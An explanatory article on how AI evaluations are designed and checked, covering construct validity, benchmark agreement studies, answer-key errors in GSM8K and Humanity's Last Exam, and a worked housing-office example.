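# Evaluating AI Models: How Tests Are Designed, Checked, Tailored, Scaled and Used

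## What an AI evaluation is and how the parts fit together

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks, a way of running an AI model on them and a rule for scoring the results. People run evaluations to support a claim about what a model can do or how it behaves. The claim may be narrow (this model extracts dates from invoices) or broad (this model can reason). The broader the claim, the further it goes beyond the tasks the model did.

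An item is one question or task, together with what counts as success on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, meant for use on many models. The protocol is the full procedure: items, prompts, model settings, number of runs and scoring. The harness is the software that sends the items to the model, collects the outputs and scores them. People use these terms differently. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tests, which many other people would call a benchmark.

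### From a construct to a claim

A construct is the ability or tendency that a test's makers want to measure, such as reasoning or the refusal of harmful requests. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so evaluators choose tasks that should require it, score the model's outputs, and infer from the scores how well the model reasons. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides an evaluation into a phenomenon (its word for the construct), a task, a metric and a claim, and uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, as one example.

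*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people, with about 1,000 held back as the test. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. That makes 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer the word problem. The metric is exact match, which means the model's final number must equal the one in the answer key. The score is the share of problems the model gets right, and the claim is that a high-scoring model can reason through several steps of arithmetic.

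Every step involves choices that affect the score. A model usually writes a paragraph, so the harness has to find the numerical answer in it. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, searched for the words "The final answer is" followed by a number, and if they didn't find that, they took the last number in the response. Under that rule, a model that correctly works out 6 but omits the phrase and then mentions the 16 guests gets no credit.

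Exact match also depends on the answer key being correct. In another sample problem from Cobbe and colleagues, Tina buys 36 cans of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, so they drink 22 cans and 14 are left. The paper's solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so exact match against that key would mark the correct answer wrong.

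The protocol also affects the score. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) solved 20.6% of the problems when trained to write out its working and 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone.

The hardest step is deciding what claim a score supports. Cobbe and colleagues observed that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and exact match counts those as successes. A later dispute is about whether wrong answers show that reasoning is missing. In a 2025 study called GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions by changing the names and numbers. They reported that 25 models did worse on the variants, and concluded that the models lack genuine reasoning.

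Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of those models and could distinguish the change in accuracy from chance in only eight. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained the change in four of those eight. A model that makes mistakes when multiplying long numbers has a weakness, but whether that weakness is a failure of reasoning depends on what "reasoning" covers, which can't be decided from a score.

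Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, trace this kind of problem to an early step in the process. They separate four levels: the background concept (the loose everyday idea), the systematized concept (an explicit definition), the instrument, and the measurements it yields. They say machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the loose idea straight to the instrument. For GSM8K, the missing definition would state whether accurate calculation with large numbers is part of the concept being measured or a nuisance to control for. Evaluators could also limit their claim to what the benchmark measures, which Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, describe as accuracy at answering math problems rather than the "mathematical reasoning" people claim.

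### What the claim is about

An evaluator also has to state what they tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's products to illustrate the difference between a model and a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Many systems also include a scaffold, which is software around the model that lets it use tools and act in repeated steps as an agent. A score for the model alone does not carry over to the product, because a web search may supply a fact that the model lacks, and a safety filter may block an answer that the model got right.

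The ability to do something also differs from the tendency to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates a tendency with an item that has no correct answer: would you prefer $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500? On average the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model may calculate all three averages correctly and still take the certain $10 because it is averse to risk. The paper tested four such tendencies and found that they led to predictable differences in task performance between systems of similar ability.

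Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows the ability relevant to its purpose. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do will try many prompts and keep the one that works best, but finding out what the model tends to do for ordinary users requires prompts like the ones they write.

### The main kinds of evaluation

Automated benchmarks give a model a fixed set of questions, and software, sometimes a language model (an AI judge), scores the answers. Agent tasks give a model tools and a goal, such as repairing a program, and check what it did. In expert review, specialists judge whether the outputs meet their profession's standards. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers try to make the system misbehave. Human uplift studies test whether AI help improves people's performance by comparing people who have the AI with people who have only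 the usual means, such as an internet search. Field tests examine a system in real or near-real conditions. In one such programme, the US standards agency NIST combines expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

Automated benchmarks are easy to repeat, which is a good reason to start with them but also a source of bias. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that deciding to automate leads evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a sample.

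A benchmark also cannot replace a study of how people use a model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people worked with it. In another study they cite, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up when it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. Studies of people can mislead too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how AI can raise a participant's score through fluent or lengthy text without improving the person's own skill.

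### Validity, reliability and reproducibility

Construct validity is how far a score is evidence about the construct rather than something else. External validity is how far a test result holds in real use. Reliability is how stable an evaluation's results are when someone repeats the measurement. (Some researchers, including Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, instead call a model reliable if it answers clear questions of a given kind correctly every time, or nearly so.) Reproducibility is whether another team that follows the same procedure gets the same result.

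A test can be reliable without being valid. One example is ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Each item pairs an X-ray with a question, and a high score is supposed to show that a model can read the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the benchmark's public training questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out test questions, it beat every leading image-reading model in the comparison and beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average.

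The model had learned cues in the wording of the questions and the structure of the benchmark. Those cues do not change, so repeating the test should put the same model on top again. The result would be stable without measuring how well the model reads X-rays.

Other benchmarks have the same problem. Asadi and colleagues ran four leading models on six widely used image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy. Text-only tests have similar flaws. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% accuracy on TruthfulQA v2, where each item has two options and chance would give 50%.

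These results do not prove that a model ignores the image or the question when it has one because, as Chandak and colleagues note, a model need not use a shortcut merely because one exists. But a high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of the intended ability until someone has measured how well a model scores without the essential input. When Asadi and colleagues told a model that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse than when they left the image out and said nothing. A benchmark maker who checks for shortcuts only by asking for guesses will therefore underestimate them.

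Practical problems also limit reproducibility. Długosz and colleagues had the GSM-Symbolic questions and the original prompt format, but still left out five of the 25 models. They excluded four OpenAI models because of cost and practicality, and one Microsoft model because of technical difficulties.

### A short history

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove that held a levelling rod at a fixed height (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*). NIST dates its work on AI evaluation to the late 1960s, when it began testing automated fingerprint identification.

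For a long time, a typical machine-learning system had one job. Researchers shared a dataset, trained their systems on one part of it and compared them on the rest. The job determined which measures they used, such as precision (the share of the system's hits that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds). *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) describes how general-purpose models disrupted this approach. A model that writes poems, code and legal summaries has no single job that determines how to score it.

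Broad language-model benchmarks became dominant and grew harder as the models improved. Early ones such as SQuAD (2016) tested whether a model could answer questions about a passage. Later, GSM8K tested school arithmetic, MMLU used exam questions from dozens of subjects, and GPQA (2023) used graduate-level science questions.

Vendrow and colleagues describe a regular life cycle for benchmarks. A new benchmark appears when the best models score below 50% on it. Scores climb until they level off at around 90–95%, and researchers move on. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the strongest models. GSM8K reached saturation faster than its makers' figures suggested. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated, using what they called a naive extrapolation, that ordinary training would need a model with 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the problems, more than 50,000 times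 the size of the largest model they used. By January 2025, leading models scored about 95%.

Agent tests came next. In SWE-bench, for example, a model has to repair faults in real open-source software, and automatic checks show whether the repair works. Researchers also began to rate tasks by how long they take a skilled person, which puts very different jobs on a common scale. By 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science was listing "open-world evaluations" as an emerging field.

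### Who uses the results

Developers run benchmarks while building a model to see whether a change has helped, and they advertise the scores at release. Good scores matter a lot to them. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to do well on one benchmark, ARC-AGI. Researchers use results to compare methods. Regulators use them too. The EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks both for the accuracy of high-risk systems and for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Buyers are another audience. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice about the draft guidance NIST AI 800-2, invites comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers. Some of these users rely on a third-party evaluator, an organisation that tests a model it neither develops nor sells.

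Buyers are often in the most awkward position, because published scores measure performance on somebody else's tasks. In an invented example, a city housing office must choose between Model A and Model B to answer tenants' questions about repairs, rent and notice periods. Both models score well on public benchmarks, but none of those benchmarks contains a question about the city's housing rules. So the staff build their own test by drawing five questions from each of 80 real letters in their files, which gives 400 items.

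The construct is the ability to answer a tenant's question correctly under the city's rules. This leaves some details to define, such as whether an answer that states the right rule but omits the deadline counts as correct. The office needs to support only the claim that one model correctly answers questions like those in its letters more often than the other, not that it reasons better.

The hypothetical office needs to test the system it will actually run, with the office's instructions and the city's rules supplied to the model. It also needs to check whether the assistant tends to assume missing facts. Suppose a tenant asks whether an eviction notice is valid but forgets to say when it arrived. A good assistant would ask for the date instead of assuming it. If every letter in the test were complete, the office wouldn't find out whether the assistant it was buying would ask.

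The 80 letters limit the claim in other ways. They come from tenants who write letters, and tenants who telephone may have different problems. The five questions about each letter all concern the same tenant, building and dispute, so a model that misreads the letter may get all five wrong.

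## Deciding what to measure and checking that a test measures it

Planning an evaluation starts with the decision it will inform. A developer who has changed a training method needs to know only whether the new version is better than the old one, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know how often it is wrong, and about what. The decision determines how broad a claim the evaluators must support. According to *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), the further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more justification it needs. A claim about accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions therefore needs less support than one about "mathematical reasoning".

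### From the decision to the task

The next step is to define the construct and its limits. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares benchmarks of "general" language or visual understanding to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to show everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary (one holds only carrots), and when Grover opens a last door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues argue that these benchmarks also claim to cover more than they can, since any dataset is finite and specific. A usable definition therefore lists what the test leaves out.

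Many constructs also have parts that need separate scores. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, as an example. Its makers attributed the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and a single score can't show which skill a model lacks. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires.

Arithmetic errors can also obscure a model's reasoning, so the GSM8K paper gave its own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues propose building a fix into the benchmark itself: the model would answer with a mathematical expression, and the scoring software would calculate the result. A model that set up the problem correctly would then lose no marks for arithmetic. This would also have removed large numbers as an issue in the later dispute over GSM-Symbolic.

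Evaluators then have to justify the task and the metric, mostly by asking what a model needs besides the intended ability to score well. Some benchmarks require answers in a strict format such as JSON, and a model can fail on the format alone. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries. If a reasoning test relies on facts about the world, they recommend first checking whether the model knows them. Evaluators can also read the wrong answers afterwards. The test is probably sound if most errors are failures of the intended ability, but it needs changing if they come from formatting or missing facts.

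### Four kinds of evidence

Once there are results, evaluators can compare them with other evidence. Psychologists, who have long measured things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, distinguish several kinds of validity, four of which matter most here.

Content validity is how well a test's tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Students take AIME, a mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers they can handle by hand. A test of mathematical ability built only from AIME questions would leave out calculation with large numbers, which language models have struggled with.

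Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts later performance. A coding benchmark has it if models that score higher go on to fix more bugs in a company's own software. In research cited by Bengio and colleagues, a model's accuracy did not reliably predict how well people worked with it, which is an example of weak predictive validity.

Convergent validity is how closely a test agrees with other tests of the same construct, and discriminant validity is how far it differs from tests of other constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains both with two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath. If both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should usually be above average on the other. But if MATH scores agree as closely with scores on a geography quiz as with FrontierMath scores, there is no evidence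 of a specifically mathematical ability, and all three tests may be measuring a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

### How often benchmark makers do this

Bean and colleagues studied how many benchmark makers take these steps. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

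Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the term (such as "harmlessness") has many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3%, the makers took all their items from whatever datasets were easily available, and in another 27.0% they took some this way. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

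Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity, and that count is generous because it includes papers that merely suggested their design captured users' intentions better. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar constructs, which is the first step in checking convergent validity.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, which matters most for questions of judgement, such as whether a definition is contested. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences. Still, the reviewers would have had to misjudge many papers for the true figure to be over half rather than close to 16.0%.

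### Comparing 56 benchmarks with one another

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked convergence and discrimination by running 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks. Of these benchmarks, 17 were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for safety concepts such as bias and refusal of harmful requests. Benchmark makers describe their aims inconsistently, so the researchers gave each benchmark one of 11 broad labels. They then dropped four saturated benchmarks and four with answer-format problems, which left 48.

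For each pair of benchmarks, they ranked the models on both and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a knowledge benchmark.

The safety benchmarks often failed the first half of this check. Among benchmarks labelled refusal, bias or safety detection (recognising unsafe content), correlations were often close to zero or negative. A model that ranks high on one bias benchmark may rank low on another, so a buyer can't substitute one "bias score" for another.

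The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. They agreed with one another, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with other reasoning benchmarks, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities.

Desai and colleagues found much the same in the individual answers. They used item response theory, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of models together. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Separate scores raised AUC by an average of 0.016 when both benchmarks were labelled as reasoning and by 0.011 when one was labelled as reasoning and the other as knowledge. The results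 therefore gave no sign that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure different abilities.

The method does find differences when they are large. Models that scored well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model turns down harmless requests. For those pairs, using separate scores raised AUC by 0.062, more than for any other pairing of labels.

#### The effect of format

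Benchmarks may also agree because they are built alike. Desai and colleagues found that the gender and race versions of one bias test agreed more closely than two gender-bias tests from different makers. If gender bias is a single thing, the two gender-bias tests should have agreed more closely.

They next looked at how benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal score their answers. The benchmarks use multiple choice, free responses with exact match, or free responses with an AI judge. Two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models alike, and sharing a format had about twice the effect of measuring the same concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers distinguished only between AI-judged benchmarks and the rest, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept no longer helped predict agreement.

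This analysis covers only three concepts, and existing benchmarks don't test every concept in every format, so it can't fully separate the two influences. Still, it means that agreement between two AI-judged benchmarks is weak evidence that they measure the same thing. A more convincing check would compare tests with different formats.

#### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly.

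BBQ produces an accuracy score and a separate bias score. Desai and colleagues tested the accuracy score by taking its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring plus and minus signs, and subtracting its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.23, so the score follows reasoning more closely than bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a higher score may only mean that the new model reasons better.

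Scores on DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, tracked knowledge more closely than bias. A model has to use details about a person, including race and gender, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger differences and so appear more biased.

#### What the correlations cannot settle

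Weak agreement does not prove that a test is bad. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Safety may be similar, because what counts as safe depends on the task, the user and the standard someone applies. Two bias benchmarks can disagree because each measures a different kind of bias well. Until their makers define which kind they mean, nobody can tell whether the benchmarks disagree for this reason or because one of them is faulty.

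Strong agreement between scores is ambiguous too, because some models may be better at nearly everything. Reasoning and knowledge scores would then rise together even if the two abilities were distinct. Desai and colleagues did not adjust for such a general factor. However, they found similar patterns in models released before and after October 2024, so their results do not depend on one generation of models.

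### Putting a number on construct validity

Kearns tackled the general factor in a master's thesis at the University of Oxford. He started from the latent factor model, which psychologists use to infer hidden abilities from test scores:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on several benchmarks, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities. L holds the weights that link each ability to each benchmark, and e is error specific to each benchmark, such as confusing instructions. If MATH and FrontierMath measure the same ability, both should have large weights on it (convergent validity), and a geography quiz should have a smaller one (discriminant validity).

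Earlier researchers who applied this to language models repeatedly found one dominant ability. In a study by Ilić and Gignac, a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in benchmark results. Kearns suspected that such factors largely reflected model size, which has no equivalent in human test-takers, so he made the hidden abilities depend on the logarithm of a model's parameter count.

He also converted the scores, because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow and because guessing earns some marks. Apart from two scaling constants, a score B becomes log[(B − c)/(1 − B)], where c is the score guessing would give. On a two-option test, c is 0.5, so a score of 75% becomes log(0.25/0.25), or 0, and 95% becomes log(0.45/0.05), or about 2.2.

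Kearns fitted his model to the scores of 4,395 open language models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which range from logic puzzles to spotting sarcasm. One factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared under the ordinary factor model, while the three largest factors in his model explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

The dominant factor disappeared, but model size doesn't seem to be the reason. When Kearns converted the scores and left size out, the three factors explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same split as with size included. Including size improved the measures of fit that penalise complexity and slightly worsened the ones that don't. The three main factors in his model still rose with size.

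He then tested whether the estimated abilities could predict unseen scores. He left out one task at a time, used the lowest 80% of scores on it to learn how it related to the abilities, and predicted the top 20%. His average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for the best existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. But his method beat the best existing one on only 12 of the 19 tasks, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). The thesis offers a useful way to quantify construct validity, but it does not establish that these abilities predict performance better than earlier methods.

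The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns adjusted for model size. Size therefore only partly explains why models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. This bears on the findings of Desai and colleagues, because adjusting for size would not be enough to show whether reasoning and knowledge are separate.

### Whether a stable ranking is enough

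Much of this work would be unnecessary if a benchmark only had to put models in the same order every time. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt makes the best-known case for valuing benchmarks by their rankings in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). It treats rankings, rather than measurements of how good each model is, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Hardt summarises the argument in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he is a director.

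His main evidence comes from image recognition, where the ImageNet benchmark drove progress for most of the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other datasets too. *ImageNot* (2024) tested an extreme case, using a dataset that differs from ImageNet as much as possible in everything but size. The researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

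Accuracy scores are much less stable than model rankings. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* cites a 2019 study that built a new test set for ImageNet. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the order of the models barely changed. A researcher choosing which design to develop further could therefore rely on the old benchmark, even though its scores were too high.

Hardt does not think this carries over to today's language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with him, reports his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. One problem is that developers train language models on vast amounts of web text, and some models have seen far more material resembling the test than others, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one. Another is that when a benchmark combines many tasks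 into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones, as adding weak candidates can in some voting systems.

His remedy for unequal preparation is to train every model on the same task-specific material before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) supports this idea. Models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems, but the rankings agreed much more closely after the researchers briefly trained each model for the task. The paper's method needs no separate training data, which makes it easier to apply.

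Preparing models equally before a test suits a researcher who wants to know which model has more potential. It is less useful to a buyer, who gets the model as its developer prepared it. A model that does better on the test only because it was trained more on similar questions will still do better for the buyer, provided the buyer's questions resemble those in the test.

A ranking can also be stable without measuring what the benchmark is meant to measure. A text-only model topped the chest X-ray benchmark ReXVQA, and accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ may rank models very consistently by their reasoning rather than their bias. For safety, Desai and colleagues' results directly undermine the ranking view, because benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently.

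Koyejo's essay usefully separates the ranking of models, the level of their scores and the construct the scores are meant to measure, since evidence for one isn't evidence for the others. A benchmark with unreliable score levels can still guide developers towards better models, but it can't certify that a model is ready for use. Hardt's evidence strongly supports using benchmarks as a guide for developers, mainly in image recognition. Construct validity is still necessary, because a benchmark used as a guide has to rank models by what people want from them.

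### What "answers correctly" means for the housing office

In the invented example, the city housing office first needs to know which of Model A and Model B does better on its own task. Staff need to agree on what counts as correct in the disputed cases before they see any answers, or they may end up bending the definition to suit the model they like. They might settle on these:

| What the model does | Ruling |
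|---|---|
| Gives the right rule and the deadline for acting on it | Correct |
| Gives the right rule but omits the deadline | Wrong, because the tenant could lose the right to object |
| Asks for a missing date that the answer depends on | Correct |
| Assumes the missing date | Wrong, even if the guess is right |
| Gives a rule that applies in other cities but not in this one | Wrong |
| Refers the tenant to staff although the rules settle the question | Wrong |
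| Gives a right and complete answer in a brusque tone | Correct, with a separate mark for tone |

The definition leaves out predicting how a court would rule and advising on homes outside the city. It also leaves out whether tenants understand the answers, which the office could find out only by asking tenants.

The construct has at least three parts: working out what the tenant is asking, finding the rule, and applying it to the facts. If the office records which part went wrong, it can tell whether a model needs clearer rules or is misreading letters. Reading comprehension makes GSM8K scores harder to interpret, but here it is part of the job, so the staff should leave the tenants' spelling mistakes and digressions in the letters.

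To check content validity, the office could compare the topics in its 400 questions with its log of telephone calls. If callers mostly ask about broken heating and the letters are mostly about rent, the test covers too little of the work. To check predictive validity once the assistant is in use, housing officers can review a sample of its replies to new letters and see whether errors are about as common as in the test.

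The method of Desai and colleagues won't work here, because two models can only be ranked in the same order or the opposite one. The office can look at individual answers instead. For convergence, a housing officer who has not seen the scores could read a sample of replies and decide which are fit to send. If that officer would often hold back replies that the test scored as correct, the definition or the scoring needs revising. For discrimination, the staff could check whether wrong answers that were given a mark were unusually long or confident.

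Even a sound ranking is only enough to decide which model to buy. The decision to let the assistant reply to tenants without an officer reading the answer first depends on how often it makes errors and what those errors are. If both models often leave out the deadline for contesting an eviction, the better one still isn't fit to answer letters about evictions without review.

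## Writing test items and correcting faulty ones

Once evaluators have defined the construct, they need items that cover it. Any test is a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so evaluators should describe that set before writing any items. In the invented example, the housing office would list the topics tenants write about, the kinds of answer they need (a date, a rule, a next step) and what makes a letter hard, such as missing facts or two problems in one letter.

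### Choosing a sample

With random sampling, every letter in the files has the same chance of selection, so the test resembles the office's mail and the score estimates how often a model will answer that mail correctly. But random sampling covers rare cases poorly. If 2% of letters concerned evictions, a sample of 80 would contain one or two on average, and about one sample in five would contain none.

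Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the letters into topics and drawing a set number from each. The office might take 20 eviction letters and 60 others. It would then have to weight the results by each topic's real share of the mail. A model that got 70% right on evictions and 90% on everything else would score 85% on the test, but 89.6% after weighting.

In targeted sampling, evaluators pick items for a particular purpose. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for simple tasks that leading models still fail. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four, each family starting from a prompt that was easy to explain, easy to solve and surprising for a top model to get wrong. One task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96–98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8%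 when they had to succeed consistently across a family. A test like this is good for exposing weaknesses, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often users will run into them, because the evaluators chose the prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be.

Convenience sampling means building a test from whatever material is available, so the test keeps features that suited the material's original purpose. A test built from AIME questions, for example, has easy arithmetic because those questions do.

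Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 55.2% used targeted sampling at least in part and only 17.1% used random sampling, so most benchmark scores don't measure how often a model would succeed across any real body of work.

### Where items come from

About two-thirds of those benchmarks drew on more than one source, so the shares below overlap. The shares come from Bean and colleagues, and the costs and faults are general tendencies.

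| Source | Share of benchmarks | Cost | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items written by people | 43.3% | High, especially with experts | One writer's mistake that no reviewer had time to catch |
| Older benchmarks | 42.6% | Very low | Old errors carry over, and models may have trained on the items |
| Human exams and other existing material | 38.2% | Low | Items suit human limits, and answers may be online |
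| AI generation | 31.2% | Low to write, higher to check | Items resemble one another, and keys repeat the generating model's mistakes |

### From draft to finished item

How hard test items should be depends on the test's purpose. An item that every model passes, or every model fails, doesn't help rank them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a harder version of CritPt, a science benchmark with 70 problems. The company, which tests models independently, made it by removing the 30 problems that seven leading models had solved on all five attempts. That makes sense for separating the strongest models, but a buyer who wants to know how often a model gets ordinary work right should keep the easy items.

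The writer then records the reference answer, including acceptable variants (units, rounding, other wordings) and the reasoning or source behind it. For the housing office, the source would be the rule and the date it took effect, since rules change.

Writers next pilot the items with a few people and models. Some runs should leave out part of the input, to catch shortcuts like those in the chest X-ray benchmark. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites DiscoveryBench, in which a model must draw hypotheses from datasets. Llama-3 scored 11.5 without the data, close to the 12.1 scored by a system that had the data. CiteBench has the opposite fault and sometimes supplies too little input. Models write a passage about some papers and are scored on its similarity to a reference passage. Some reference passages contain facts that were not in the material supplied,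 so a model that sticks to its sources loses marks. Writers can revise or drop faulty items before the main run.

### What a wrong answer key does

If a test has 1,000 questions and 5% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model gets 950 marks, or 95%. A weaker model makes 20 mistakes on the correctly keyed questions, but it shares some of the question writers' misconceptions and matches 30 of the 50 wrong keys. It gets 960 marks and ranks above the perfect model.

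Such errors in the answer key matter less when one model scores 40% and another 60%. When both models score near 100%, a lead of a point or two may come entirely from these errors. Leading models have scored that high on GSM8K, for example, whose sample problems include the wrong answer about Tina's cans of soda.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to wrong answer keys, partly because of how their makers select questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote questions, attracted by co-authorship and $500,000 in prizes. Each question needed a short, unambiguous answer that a web search would not quickly find.

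Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before it could go to reviewers. A question advanced only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped refine them, and the organisers approved the final set.

A question with a wrong answer key is more likely to pass a filter like this, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. If, hypothetically, 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or 27%. Human reviewers would have to catch them, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, HLE's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question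 and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

#### The audits

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and outside experts. According to Ríos (2025), *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. HLE's makers then had experts review a similar subset and found a disagreement rate of 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The estimate therefore depends a lot on what counts as a wrong answer. Published papers can be wrong too, but even 18% is high for an answer key.

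In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Where a question looked repairable, two teams independently proposed corrections and another expert settled the final version. They left 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain.

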